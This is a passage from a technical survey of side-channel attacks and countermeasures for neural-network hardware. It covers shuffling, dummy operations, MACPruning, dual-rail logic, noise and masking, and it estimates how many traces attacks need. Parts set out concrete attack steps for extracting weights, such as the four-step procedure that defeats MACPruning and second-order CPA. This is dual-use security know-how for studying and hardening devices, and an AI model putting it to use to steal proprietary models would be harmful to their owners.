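The correct function stood out after about 2,000 measurements. Fewer may be enough, because an average of 200 such times has a standard error of 0.3 microseconds, while the functions are at least 2.1 microseconds apart. A layer with 1,000 neurons evaluates its function 1,000 times per inference, so two inferences supply 2,000 measurements if the attacker can find the start and end of each evaluation in the trace.

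In a large neuron, the delays add proportionally less time than the table suggests, because most of the running time goes into multiplications. Breier and colleagues estimated the overhead for a neuron with 4,096 inputs, as in the output layer of the image classifier VGG-19. Its multiplications and additions take about 90 milliseconds, so the delay adds between 2.8% and 11%. With 100 inputs, the arithmetic takes only about 2.3 milliseconds, and an average delay would make the neuron take nearly four times as long. The researchers had switched off compiler optimization, which made each multiplication take about 80 clock cycles.

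Random delays also shift everything that follows them, which hinders CPA. But these delays fall between neurons, so the products within a neuron stay evenly spaced. An attacker can cut the trace at the start of each neuron, line up the pieces and proceed as if there were no delays. Attacks on ciphers have long used this approach. Casalino and colleagues describe two versions, one that recognizes the delays by their shape and deletes them, and one that recognizes the operations of interest and keeps only those.

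### Activation functions that always take the same time

Tyvodar and colleagues removed the timing differences instead of hiding them. Their code runs the same sequence of instructions for every input, so it can't use branches, which are instructions that jump to different code depending on a condition.

A program can choose between two values without a branch by turning the comparison into a mask, a word whose bits are all 1 or all 0. It ANDs one value with the mask, ANDs the other with the inverted mask, and ORs the results. With 4-bit words, choosing between 5 (0101) and 0 gives 0101 if the mask is 1111 and 0000 if the mask is 0000.

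The exponentials need a different solution, because their usual software takes a varying number of steps. The researchers replaced tanh with a fraction that always takes the same additions, multiplications and one division. With whole-number coefficients, it is

$$\tanh(x) \approx \frac{x\,(x^6 + 378x^4 + 17325x^2 + 135135)}{28x^6 + 3150x^4 + 62370x^2 + 135135}$$

For $x = 1$, this agrees with the true value, 0.761594, to six decimal places. It becomes inaccurate for large inputs, so beyond ±4.97 the program returns 1 or −1. At that point, rounding to 1 causes the same error as the formula. Sigmoid uses the same fraction, because

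$$\text{sigmoid}(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)$$

Two newer functions, GELU and Swish, are smooth relatives of ReLU and can also use it.

ReLU needs no such arithmetic, so the program computes the fraction anyway and discards the result. A few instructions that do nothing even out the remaining differences. When the researchers protected ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, each took exactly 88 cycles for every input they tried. Adding GELU and Swish raised the common time to 108 cycles:

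| Function | Average cycles without protection | Cycles with protection |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 | 108 |
| Sigmoid | 161 | 108 |
| Tanh | 157 | 108 |
| GELU | 103 | 108 |
| Swish | 174 | 108 |

Networks that use sigmoid, tanh or Swish run faster with the protection because the fraction replaces slow library functions. ReLU takes 12 times as long, but each neuron evaluates it only once, however many products it computes. The largest error was about 0.0001 for tanh and 0.001 for Swish.

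The compiler can undo this protection. An ordinary conditional expression gave constant timing for ReLU, but the limits of the other functions needed explicit masks. The researchers checked the generated code at three optimization levels and warn that whole-program optimization may bring the branches back.

The method hides timing, but Tyvodar and colleagues did not study power consumption or electromagnetic emission in the same depth. A mask is likely to leak strongly through both. In a 32-bit register, its Hamming weight is either 32 or 0, the largest difference possible, so the trace could show which value the program selected. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an attack that clusters side-channel measurements of an earlier constant-time ReLU. Combined with a mathematical attack, this extracts the weights of networks that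 output only the winning class.

### Dummy operations

In a power trace, a delay made of idle instructions looks different from a multiplication. A dummy operation is harder to recognize because the device multiplies realistic numbers and stores a result that nothing uses. ShuffleV's dummy instructions, for example, stopped an attack that shuffling alone had not fully stopped.

If a device inserts a dummy product before each real product with probability 1/2, it has inserted 50 dummies on average by the 100th real product, with a standard deviation of 5. The most likely position for that product has a probability of only about 8%, so an attacker who examines that single moment needs about $1/0.08^2$, or roughly 160, times as many traces as without the dummies. An attacker who adds up the power over the 21 most likely positions captures the product in about 96% of traces and needs only about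 20 times as many. The dummies increase the number of multiplications by 50% on average.

The calculation assumes that the attacker can't tell a dummy product from a real one. Even a small difference, such as always writing dummy results to a different register, could break this assumption. The decision to insert a dummy must not show up in the trace either.

### Parasite: extra layers in front of the network

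Extra operations can also change the inputs that CPA relies on. In *Parasite* (2022), Chabanne, Danger and colleagues put small convolutional layers between the input and the protected network. The method comes from *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), which uses such layers to defend against mathematical attacks.

The added layers approximate the identity function, so they output the image they receive with some noise. The network still mostly gives the same answers. But the attacker knows only the original image, not the slightly different numbers that the first real layer multiplies by its weights. The attacker's prediction of each running sum is therefore slightly wrong, and the errors grow as the sum gets longer.

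An attacker could treat a fixed parasitic layer as the first layer and recover its weights, so Chabanne and colleagues apply the parasitic layers dynamically, while the device is running.

The parasitic-layer defence was tested only in simulation, under ideal conditions for the attacker. The attacker used 128 traces to extract four convolutional layers of MobileNetV2, an image classifier for phones and small devices. The original network's accuracy was 71.41%. With one parasitic layer and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the copy's accuracy fell to 12.9%, but with a standard deviation of 0.01 it was still 71.41%. The protection therefore depends on how much noise the network can tolerate. An attacker with thousands of traces might also average out much of the noise.

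### MACPruning: skipping input pixels

Skipping operations misaligns the power traces without adding work. *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a classifier can often recognize a picture with missing pixels. At each inference, the device ignores a random selection of pixels and skips every multiplication that involves them. The researchers train the network on incomplete images so that it learns to tolerate missing pixels.

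MACPruning protects only the first layer, because an attacker who can't calculate its outputs can't attack the next one.

Skipping changes both the timing of a product and the running sum. Suppose a neuron's first three products are 15, 8 and 20, and the attacker is interested in the third:

| Skipped products | Position of the third product | Running sum after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3rd | 43 |
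| First | 2nd | 28 |
| Second | 2nd | 35 |
| First and second | 1st | 20 |

The device may also skip the third product, and then the trace contains no leakage from that product's weight. A prediction of 43 therefore fits only some of the traces, and the attacker can't tell which ones.

### The claimed exponential gain

Let $p$ be the probability that the device processes a pixel, with $p$ at least 1/2. The attacker does best by assuming that the device skipped nothing, which is true for the first $j$ products with probability $p^j$. The correlation shrinks by this factor, so the number of traces grows by

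$$R = \frac{1}{p^{2j}}$$

With $p = 1/2$, attacking the $j$-th weight takes $4^j$ times as many traces as without protection, which is 1,024 times as many for the fifth weight. Ding and colleagues consider the protection successful if it raises the number of traces a thousandfold, for example from 1,000 to a million. By this standard, only about the first five of the 864 weights in the first layer of MobileNetV2 are exposed.

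They also considered a stronger attacker who combines all the cases in which the weight's product lands at the same moment. In the table above, the cases where the device skipped either the first or the second product both put the third product in position 2. If $j$ is the weight's position in the sum, the number of traces then grows by at least

$$R = \left[\binom{j-1}{\lfloor pj \rfloor}\, p^{\lfloor pj \rfloor+1} (1-p)^{j-\lfloor pj \rfloor-1}\right]^{-2}$$

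For $p = 1/2$, the two formulas diverge quickly:

| Position of the weight | Attack on one case | Lower limit for an attack on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 28 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 66 |
| 27 | about $2 \times 10^{16}$ | 167 |
| 160 | about $10^{96}$ | about 1,000 |

The factor now grows linearly with the position $j$ instead of exponentially, and is about $6.3j$ for large $j$. Ding and colleagues call this attack theoretical because it is hard to combine so many different predictions. They also argue that it would do little harm, because it would expose only 160 of the 864 weights and a useful copy needs about 70% of them.

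This argument treats the 864 weights as one long sequence, but MobileNetV2's first layer has 32 filters with 27 weights each, and every filter starts a new running sum. An attacker who can find the start of each sum in the trace has to deal with at most 26 earlier products. The lower limit is then 167 or less for every weight in the layer. Even a million traces would take less than a day to record at BarraCUDA's speed.

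### Accuracy and running time

Skipping half the pixels at random reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, by 5.35% of its original value. Ding and colleagues therefore developed a map of important pixels that the device never skips.

They give every pixel a trainable score and train the map to classify well while keeping only a fraction $q$ of the pixels. The highest-scoring pixels become the important ones and cluster near the centre of the image, where the object usually is. To process a fraction $p$ of the pixels overall, the device always processes the important pixels and processes each of the others with probability $(p-q)/(1-q)$. If $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.4$, it always processes 40% of the pixels and each of the others half the time.

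| Network | Original accuracy | All pixels random, $p = 0.7$ | With important pixels, $p = 0.7$, $q = 0.4$ | Extra time, all random | Extra time, with important pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 93.15% | 89.9% | 91.5% | 0.27% | 0.61% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.06% | 88.7% | 91.5% | 0.26% | 0.58% |
| GoogleNet | 92.84% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 1.01% | 2.23% |

The accuracies with protection are calculated from the relative losses in the paper. The running times rise only slightly because the first layer is a small part of each network. By the paper's cycle counts, the checks make that layer about 45% slower if all pixels are random, and nearly three times as slow with the map. Checking only whether to skip a product would save time overall if the device skipped more than about 55% of the pixels, but that would reduce accuracy further.

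The researchers then measured the electromagnetic emission of a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz. For each of several early weights, they compared signal strength with and without skipping, using 100,000 traces per measurement. The signal weakened as the exponential formula predicted. They already knew the correct weights and looked at the moment where each one leaked most, so the experiment tested the formula but not an attack that reads the skips from the trace.

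### Double Strike: reading the skips from the trace

Casalino and colleagues found that such an attacker can undo the defence. The program first checks whether a pixel is important. If not, it checks a random bit to decide whether to skip the pixel. Each check is a branch, so the three outcomes produce sections of the trace with different lengths and shapes.

The attack prepares the traces in four steps:

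1. Find the patterns for an important product, an unimportant product that the device executes, and one that it skips.
2. Slide the three patterns along each trace and label every product with the best match.
3. Set the skipped pixels to 0 in the attacker's copy of the input, so that the predicted running sums are correct again.
4. Cut out the stretches with important products and join them together. The device always computes these products in the same order, so the new traces line up.

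In the example with the products 15, 8 and 20, the attacker uses the labels to choose which of the four running sums to predict. Mistakes in the labels are easy to spot, since important pixels must appear in the same places in every trace. The attacker can keep the largest group of traces whose labels put the important pixels in the same places.

Casalino and colleagues had to write their own version of MACPruning because the original code was not public. They ran it on a Cortex-M4 at 7.37 MHz with the same small network as in their unprotected baseline, whose first layer had 5 neurons with 32 inputs each. The device skipped each unimportant product with a probability of 1/2. They again attacked seven weights per neuron, now five important and two unimportant, with five sets of 50,000 traces:

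| | Important weights recovered | Unimportant weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MACPruning, standard CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, after the four steps | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The baseline attack, which recovered 34 of the 35 weights, missed the same one, so the defence was probably not the cause.

Standard CPA recovered three weights, all in the first neuron, where the device skipped at most one earlier product. The exponential formula applies when every earlier pixel is random, but important pixels add no uncertainty, so a weight that follows one random pixel and any number of important ones is only about four times as hard to find.

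Step 4 removes the products of unimportant weights, so the attack wasn't designed to recover those weights. It found the two unimportant weights because this processor also leaks information about a weight while it computes the next product, and each of them came just before an important weight. If other unimportant products lie between an unimportant weight's product and the next important one, the attacker has to rely on traces in which the device skipped all of them, so each one doubles the number of traces needed.

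As in the baseline, the test assumed that the attacker already knew the earlier weights, which made one part of the attack easier. This assumption matters because the running sum also includes unimportant products that the device happens to execute. An attacker who has worked out the map could avoid the problem by setting all the unimportant pixels to 0, so that their products add nothing to the sum. In a convolutional network, each weight multiplies many pixels, so the attacker could also look for positions near the centre where the device rarely skips anything. Neither paper tested these approaches.

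### Why removing the branches would not be enough

An obvious repair is to remove the branches. Casalino and colleagues describe a version that calculates the address of one of two functions, one that computes the product and one that skips it, and then calls that function. Important products and executed unimportant ones now look alike. But the attacker can still distinguish a computed product from a skipped one, and important products are never skipped. The attacker therefore marks a product as important if it appears in every trace. For example, with S for skipped and E for executed, three inferences might show:

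| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference 1 | S | E | E | E | S |
| Inference 2 | E | E | E | S | S |
| Inference 3 | E | S | E | E | E |
| Conclusion | Random | Random | Important | Random | Random |

An unimportant pixel that the device processes half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in all of 20 traces. If the labels are correct, a few dozen traces are therefore enough to find the map, and the attack then continues as before. The researchers made this argument on paper and did not run the branch-free version. The argument applies to any network that MACPruning can protect, because the map preserves accuracy only if the device always computes the important products.

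Computing every product and replacing the unwanted pixels with 0 would make the timing constant. But the traces would then line up without preparation, leaving only the running sum to hide. Loading a 0 also draws less power than loading most other pixel values, so an attacker who knows the image might still be able to tell which pixels the device dropped.

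## Balanced logic, added noise and parallel hardware

Delays, dummy operations and skipped pixels move a weight's leakage to another place in the trace without weakening it. Hardware designers can also weaken the leakage by making the circuit draw nearly the same power for every value or by adding noise.

### Dual-rail precharge logic

An ordinary wire uses power mainly when its bit changes, so an attacker can predict power consumption from the Hamming distance between successive values. Dual-rail precharge logic gives every bit a second wire with the opposite value, so a 1 travels as (1, 0) and a 0 as (0, 1). The circuit also resets both wires to 0 in every clock cycle, a step called precharge, because otherwise neither wire would change when the bit stayed the same. Exactly one wire then rises to 1, whatever the bit's value, and falls again at the next reset.

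| Bit in two successive cycles | Changes on an ordinary wire | Changes on two opposite wires | Changes on two opposite wires with reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, then 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, then 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Each operation has to produce both a value and its complement. For the AND of $a$ and $b$, an AND gate computes $ab$, and an OR gate computes the complement of $ab$ from the complements of $a$ and $b$. Exactly one of the two outputs is 1, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. During the reset, all the inputs are 0, so both gates output 0 and the reset spreads through the circuit like a wave. Engineers call this version wave dynamic differential logic (WDDL).

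The constant activity increases power consumption. A wire that carries random bits changes in half of all clock cycles, while a pair of wires with reset makes two changes in every cycle, four times as many. The circuit also needs at least two gates for each original one, and time for the reset.

### Why the two wires rarely match

The energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance, which grows with its length and the number of gates it feeds. If the wire that rises for a 1 has a capacitance of 10 units and the wire that rises for a 0 has 11, the power differs by 1 unit between the two values, compared with 10 units on an ordinary wire that either rises or doesn't. The signal is a tenth as strong, so the correlation falls to about a tenth and the attacker needs about 100 times as many traces. A mismatch of 5% instead of 10% would raise the factor to 400. But the mismatch is the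 same in every trace, so averaging doesn't remove it.

According to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, chip design tools place and connect gates without guaranteeing that all wires have the same capacitance, and there seems to be no simple way to make the tools guarantee it. On an FPGA the designer has even less control, because the wires are already on the chip and the software only chooses among them.

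Timing can also leak the data. In the gate pair above, the OR gate switches as soon as its first input rises, while the AND gate switches only after both have risen. Even two perfectly matched wires lie in different places, so a small electromagnetic probe may be closer to one than to the other. In *BoMaNet*, Dubey and colleagues cite a study by Immler and others on how dual-rail logic fails on FPGAs under such localized measurements.

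### MaskedNet's balanced sign bit

MaskedNet uses dual-rail logic only for the sign bit of each addition, the one bit that its arithmetic shares leave dependent on the input. An ordinary adder computes the other bits. When the circuit adds two 8-bit numbers $a$ and $b$, the sign of the 9-bit sum is

$$s_8 = a_7 \oplus b_7 \oplus c$$

where $a_7$ and $b_7$ are the signs of the two numbers and $c$ is the carry from the bits below. Dubey and colleagues rewrote this formula using only NAND gates (AND gates with inverted outputs) and replaced each with a balanced version. Each adder passes both the sign and its complement to the next row of the tree.

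To test the balance, the researchers recorded 100,000 traces, split them into two groups by the value of the sign bit and compared the groups' average power. The difference passed the 99.99% confidence limit after about 40,000 traces. The researchers could sort the traces this way only because they knew the random numbers. An attacker would have to sort them by the pixel's brightness, which has a correlation of only about 0.5 with the sign bit. A real attack on this bit might therefore need four times as many traces, or around 160,000.

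The gain from balancing is unknown because there was no matching test of an ordinary sign bit. The registers between the rows of adders may be a weak point because they use SDDL, a simpler relative of WDDL. A Georgia Tech course teaches that WDDL removes the power leak but SDDL does not. The extra area needed for the balanced adders is also unclear, since Dubey and colleagues give the area only for the whole masked design.

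Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended dual-rail precharge logic to systolic arrays, which are grids of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours, in *Dual-Rail Precharge Logic-Based Side-Channel Countermeasure for DNN Systolic Array*. Balancing a complete MAC unit takes much more work than balancing one sign bit, because the designer has to duplicate every gate of an 8-bit multiplier and its adder.

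### Balancing only a counter

In a BNN, balancing can add much less overhead because the circuit only has to count. If the bits 1 and 0 stand for +1 and −1, a neuron compares each input bit with its weight bit and counts the matches. Computation-in-memory chips make the comparisons inside the memory cells and send the results one by one to a counter. An ordinary counter changes state only when it receives a 1, so its power consumption reveals the result of each comparison.

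Mir, El Arrassi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it Darker*, replaced it with a counter that always moves. It adds 1 for every match. For the other bits it adds 1 and subtracts 1 in turn, so they cancel in pairs:

| Clock cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the comparison | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary counter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
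| Counter that always moves | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The number of zeros here is odd, so the circuit subtracts 1 at the end to get the correct count of 3. The counter also uses Gray code, in which successive numbers differ in only one bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes 010 to 110, whereas in ordinary binary it changes all three bits, from 011 to 100. So only one bit of the counter switches in each cycle, whatever the data.

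The circuit also shuffles the results in groups of eight before counting them. Mir and colleagues measured an FPGA version at 25 MHz. CPA on the unprotected circuit needed 4,500 traces, and on the protected one it failed with a million. They calculated the costs for a 40-nanometre chip and compared them with masking in the style of BoMaNet:

| | Always-moving counter and shuffling | Boolean masking |
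|---|---|---|
| Extra area | 37% | 470% |
| Extra power | 51.2% | 683% |
| Extra clock cycles | 0% | 3% |

These percentages refer to the small counting circuit, which has an area of about 500 square micrometres, not to the whole chip. The Gray-code counter reduced the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, by 0.48% on MNIST. Adding a decoder would avoid this loss.

The failure of an attack with a million traces is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Mir and colleagues estimate that the chance of the same order occurring twice is $(1/8)^{16}$, or about one in 280 trillion, and conclude that attacks are infeasible. But, as with BlackJack, the number of possible orders doesn't determine how many traces an attack needs. Each result can appear at only eight moments, so an attack on one moment needs about $8^2 = 64$ times as many traces as with a fixed order, or 288,000. The balanced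 counter lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio from 6.6 to −1.8 decibels, which multiplies the number of traces by between 2 and 7, depending on how noisy the rest of the chip is. An attack would therefore need between 0.6 and 2 million traces, so the test may have stopped just short of succeeding.

The design may also still leak through a one-bit flag that records whether the number of zeros so far is odd. As described, this flag has to change with every 0 and keep its value with every 1, which is the behaviour the new counter avoids.

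*Periphery-Aware Power Side-Channel Hardening for Digital CIM-BNN Accelerators* (Mir, Aljuffri and colleagues, 2026) compared several counter designs in the same kind of circuit. Duplicating the circuit and equalizing both Hamming weight and Hamming distance worked better than traditional dual-rail logic.

### Noise generators

A noise generator is a circuit that switches at random and does nothing else. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the part of the power that the attacker predicts, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of everything else. If the two are independent, then

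$$\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}, \qquad N \propto \frac{1}{\rho^2} = 1 + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_s^2}$$

When the noise is much stronger than the signal, doubling its variance therefore doubles the number of traces. (*Make it Darker* uses a rule by which the number would quadruple, which overstates the value of noise.)

Greatly increasing the number of traces an attacker needs takes a lot of added noise. At a correlation of 0.1, the noise already has 99 times the variance of the signal. To make the attacker collect 100 times as many traces, the designer must lower the correlation to 0.01, which requires noise with 9,999 times the variance of the signal. The noise generator would have to supply 100 times as much variance as all the existing noise.

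A noise generator wastes most of its power if its cells switch independently. A thousand cells that each switch with probability 1/2 produce 500 changes per cycle on average, with a standard deviation of only 16. The average uses power but hides nothing because it is constant. If one random bit controls all 1,000 cells, the average stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 500, so the variance is 1,000 times as large. The attacker can then easily see in each trace whether the block was on or off, and correct for it. Blocks of different sizes, each with its own random bit, are a compromise between the two.

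An attacker who feeds the same input to the device 100 times and averages the traces reduces the standard deviation of the noise tenfold without changing the signal. Because the weights never change, the attacker can average as many traces as necessary. A noise generator in one corner of the chip may also have little effect on a probe held over another corner.

Moderate noise can do little to hide leakage. Mir and colleagues still saw obvious leakage after adding 20 decibels of noise in circuit simulations of their in-memory design. It is unclear whether they simulated the protected version or the original. They then switched to measurements on the FPGA.

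Noise can also be designed to mislead an attacker's machine learning model. *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks* (2023) addresses attackers who use such models to analyse power traces. An adversarial attack is a small, carefully chosen disturbance that makes a model give wrong answers, so the defender can aim for a large effect with little noise. This approach is less obviously useful against CPA, which doesn't use a trained model.

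### Computing with remainders

In a residue number system, the device replaces each number with its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. With the moduli 7, 8 and 9, the number 13 becomes (6, 5, 4) and 17 becomes (3, 1, 8). Multiplying them position by position and taking remainders again gives (4, 5, 5). Among the numbers from 0 to 503, only 221 has these remainders, and 221 is 13 × 17. The short calculations for each modulus run in parallel and don't pass carries to each other, which makes them fast.

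Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian (2025), in *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks*, used this system as a defence for the first convolutional layer of LeNet-5 on an FPGA. They chose the moduli 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025, which can represent numbers up to about a billion. A converter turns the results back into binary before the next layer, and the other layers remain unprotected. CPA needed the following numbers of traces:

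| Target | Traces | Compared with binary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binary circuit | 20,000 | 1 |
| Result after conversion back to binary | 40,000 | 2 |
| Remainder modulo 1,024 | 60,000 | 3 |
| Remainders modulo 1,023 and 1,025 | No success with 150,000 | More than 7.5 |

An attacker will choose the easiest target, so the defence improves protection by a factor of 2. The higher factors matter only if the designer also protects the converted result, which is part of the circuit.

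The system is weak because it contains no randomness. The attacker knows the input and guesses the weight, so they can calculate the three remainders as easily as the ordinary product. ModuloNET also uses a fixed modulus, but combines it with fresh random shares. Morshedzadeh and colleagues argue that an attacker who doesn't know the moduli can't reconstruct the numbers. However, they call their own moduli well known, and an attacker could try the common sets.

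The test found no leakage in 20,000 traces, but the attack on the converted result succeeded with 40,000, so the test used too few traces to show much.

A factor of 2 or 3 in the number of traces adds very little protection in practice. At the BarraCUDA attack's recording speed, 20,000 traces take about 19 minutes and 60,000 take about an hour. The choice of weight can make more difference than this defence does. On the unprotected processor that Narkthong and colleagues attacked, the hardest weight to recover took more than four times as many traces as the easiest. Shuffling just two operations would also double the number of traces needed, even if the attacker adds up the power at both moments.

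The defence increased LUT use by 53%, from 12,540 to 19,200, and flip-flop use by 34%. MNIST accuracy didn't change. Morshedzadeh and colleagues say that energy consumption stayed close to that of the binary version, but they give no figures.

### Parallel units with different inputs

Hardware that performs many multiplications at once produces noise as a side effect. How much this noise protects the network depends on whether the units process different inputs or the same one.

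If $n$ similar units process independent inputs, the unit under attack contributes $1/n$ of the data-dependent variance. Even without any other noise, its correlation falls to $1/\sqrt n$, so the attacker needs about $n$ times as many traces. The other units act like a noise generator, and their contribution averages out over more traces.

Dubey and colleagues recovered weights from MaskedNet's unprotected adder tree, although it performs up to 1,024 additions in parallel on different pixels. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units* discusses a 2020 attack in which Yoshida and others recovered the weights from a systolic array of 3 × 3 units by running several correlation attacks one after another to reduce the noise.

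### Parallel units that share an input

Fully connected layers multiply each input by a weight in every neuron, so an accelerator can compute several neurons in parallel by sending the same input to all of them. The power consumption of the units the attacker is not targeting then depends on the same input as the attacker's prediction, so it is not independent noise.

Suppose that two units hold the weights 5 and 6 and receive the same inputs, and that the power follows the Hamming weight of each product without noise:

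| Input | Unit with weight 5 | Unit with weight 6 | Measured total | Prediction for a wrong weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Correlation with the total | 0.65 | 0.76 | | 0.94 |

An incorrect weight ranks first, although both correct weights are in the circuit. Repeating the measurement wouldn't change this, because there is no noise to average out.

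Zhu, Lin and Zhou, in *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (2025), turned this effect into a defence. A common layout for convolutional layers computes one filter at a time, multiplying several different inputs in parallel. The researchers instead sent one input at a time to the weights of many channels. They tested the first layers of three networks on a PYNQ-Z2, a small FPGA board, in a set-up that imitates a cloud FPGA shared by several users:

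| | Weights recovered | Average rank of the correct weight among 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout, all three networks | More than 96% | Below 1.5 |
| Shared input, LeNet-5 (6 channels) | About 24% | Above 45 |
| Shared input, VGG-16 and MobileNet (8 to 32 channels) | Less than 4.5% | 100 to 130 |

Random guessing would give an average rank of 128.5, so the attack on the two larger networks recovered almost no information. The original layout was parallel too, so the protection came from sharing the input. The one-page paper omits the number of traces used in the attack.

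### How many parallel units are enough

In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich used a row of MAC units that all receive the same 8-bit input. Each unit multiplies it by its own 8-bit weight and adds the product to a 32-bit register.

They first simulated the circuit 10,000 times without noise. The attack on the first product failed from about ten units, and attacks on later running sums failed from about 15. The correlation of the correct candidate did not fall to zero. For the eighth running sum, with $n$ units, it roughly followed

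$$\rho(n) = 0.482\,e^{-0.507n} + 0.393$$

so it levelled off at about 0.39, but wrong candidates then correlated more strongly. (The formula is a rough fit for small arrays. It gives 0.68 for a single unit, where the simulated correlation is 1.)

The researchers then built the circuit on an Artix-7 FPGA, ran it at 1 MHz and recorded 100,000 traces for each number of units. They couldn't recover a weight from the first product even with a single unit, because loading the next input drew more power than storing the product. So they guessed the first two weights together, which gave 65,536 candidates. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to recover the pair. The correct pair had a correlation of 0.79 and the best wrong pair 0.77, a much smaller gap than in the simulation.

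With eight or more units, none of the correct candidates ranked first. The result was the same when the attacker already knew seven weights and searched only for the eighth, and when the weights came from a trained MNIST classifier. The researchers conclude that attacking a larger array would require a local electromagnetic probe that picks up no more than four units.

They recommend masking or shuffling for accelerators with fewer than 15 parallel units. Above that number, they consider these defences worthwhile only against stronger attackers, such as those with local probes. Parallelism also makes shuffling less effective. If a device computes the 1,024 neurons of a layer eight at a time, each neuron has only 128 possible positions, and by the $p^2$ rule the gain from shuffling falls from about a million to about 16,000.

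The threshold of 15 applies to an attacker who guesses the weights of one unit and treats the others as noise. In the two-unit example, an attacker who tests pairs of weights would find that 5 and 6 together predict the total exactly. Two units with 8-bit weights give 65,536 candidate pairs, as many as the researchers tested for two successive weights. Three units give about 17 million candidates, and eight give $2^{64}$, far too many to test directly.

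An attacker who has profiled a second device might do better still. No two units are wired exactly alike, so they contribute unequally to the total, and the attacker could use these differences to separate their weights. The study didn't test profiled attacks, so I would treat 15 units as a limit for simple CPA rather than a guarantee.

### Attacks on larger parallel hardware

Real accelerators often mix both kinds of parallelism. The Munich researchers discuss one design for recognizing spoken keywords, with an 8 × 8 grid of units. Eight units share each input, and the other 56 process different data. Their simulation suggests that an attack could succeed, since fewer than 15 units share an input, but their measurements suggest that it would fail.

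A 2024 attack by Gongye and others on a highly parallel commercial-style accelerator had a similar limit. They recovered filter weights in the first two layers from electromagnetic traces, but only for filters with one input channel and one output channel, and only by setting all but one input to zero. With two channels, the accelerator processes several unknown weights at once, so the attacker has to guess them together or use a local probe to find a single unit.

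Graphics processors are harder to attack than small FPGA circuits, but parallelism hasn't made them immune. Casalino and colleagues list them with ordinary processors and FPGAs among the platforms from which researchers have recovered weights. BarraCUDA used 15 million traces, 750 times as many as the Munich researchers needed for a single unit on their FPGA, though the set-ups differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to parallelism.

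## Second-order attacks and the limits of leakage tests

Noise alone gives limited protection, because doubling its variance only doubles the number of traces an attacker needs. It helps more on a masked device, where the attacker has to combine two noisy readings.

### How an attacker combines two shares

Suppose a chip holds a secret bit $s$ as two Boolean shares, $m$ and $s \oplus m$, where $m$ is random. It handles both shares in the same clock cycle, and each share that is 1 draws one unit of power:

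| Secret bit | Shares | Power | Average power for this bit | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average power is 1 for both values of the secret bit, so a first-order attack fails. But the power varies if the bit is 0 and stays constant if it is 1. To exploit this, the attacker takes each reading, subtracts the average power at that moment, and squares the result. CPA on these centred squares then works as it does on an unmasked device.

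Software usually handles the shares one after the other. In that case the attacker multiplies the two centred readings, $(l_1-\bar l_1)(l_2-\bar l_2)$. Each share lies half a unit above or below its average, so the product is +1/4 if the shares are equal and −1/4 if they differ. The attacker also has to find the two moments when the shares are handled, which takes a long search in a long trace.

Squaring amplifies the noise as well. If the noise is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the number of traces in this example is proportional to

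$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = 1+4\sigma^2 \ \text{ without masking}, \qquad \frac{1}{\rho^2} = 1+8\sigma^2+8\sigma^4 \ \text{ with two shares}$$

When the noise is strong, doubling its variance therefore quadruples the number of traces a second-order attack needs.

### Second-order attacks on masked networks

Dubey and colleagues attacked the activation function of MaskedNet, their design with arithmetic shares, by centring and squaring the power readings. The attack succeeded after about 3,700 traces, compared with 200 when the masks were off. The device takes 0.3 milliseconds per inference, so it can run 3,700 in about a second. The masks raised the trace count only 18-fold because the board had little noise, as the researchers point out. They did not try a second-order attack on the adder tree. The tree processes the two shares in separate passes, so an attacker would have to multiply readings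 from different moments.

In *Bake It Till You Make It*, Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt ModuloNET, the design with modular shares, on an Artix-7 FPGA. Their version had only 100 inputs and 64 hidden neurons.

| Target | First-order attack, masks off | First-order attack, masks on | Second-order attack, masks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, activation function | 200 traces | Failed with 100,000 | 3,700 |
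| Rebuilt ModuloNET, hidden layer | 230,000 | Failed with 500,000 | 200,000 |
| Rebuilt ModuloNET, output layer | 70,000 | Failed with 500,000 | 200,000 |

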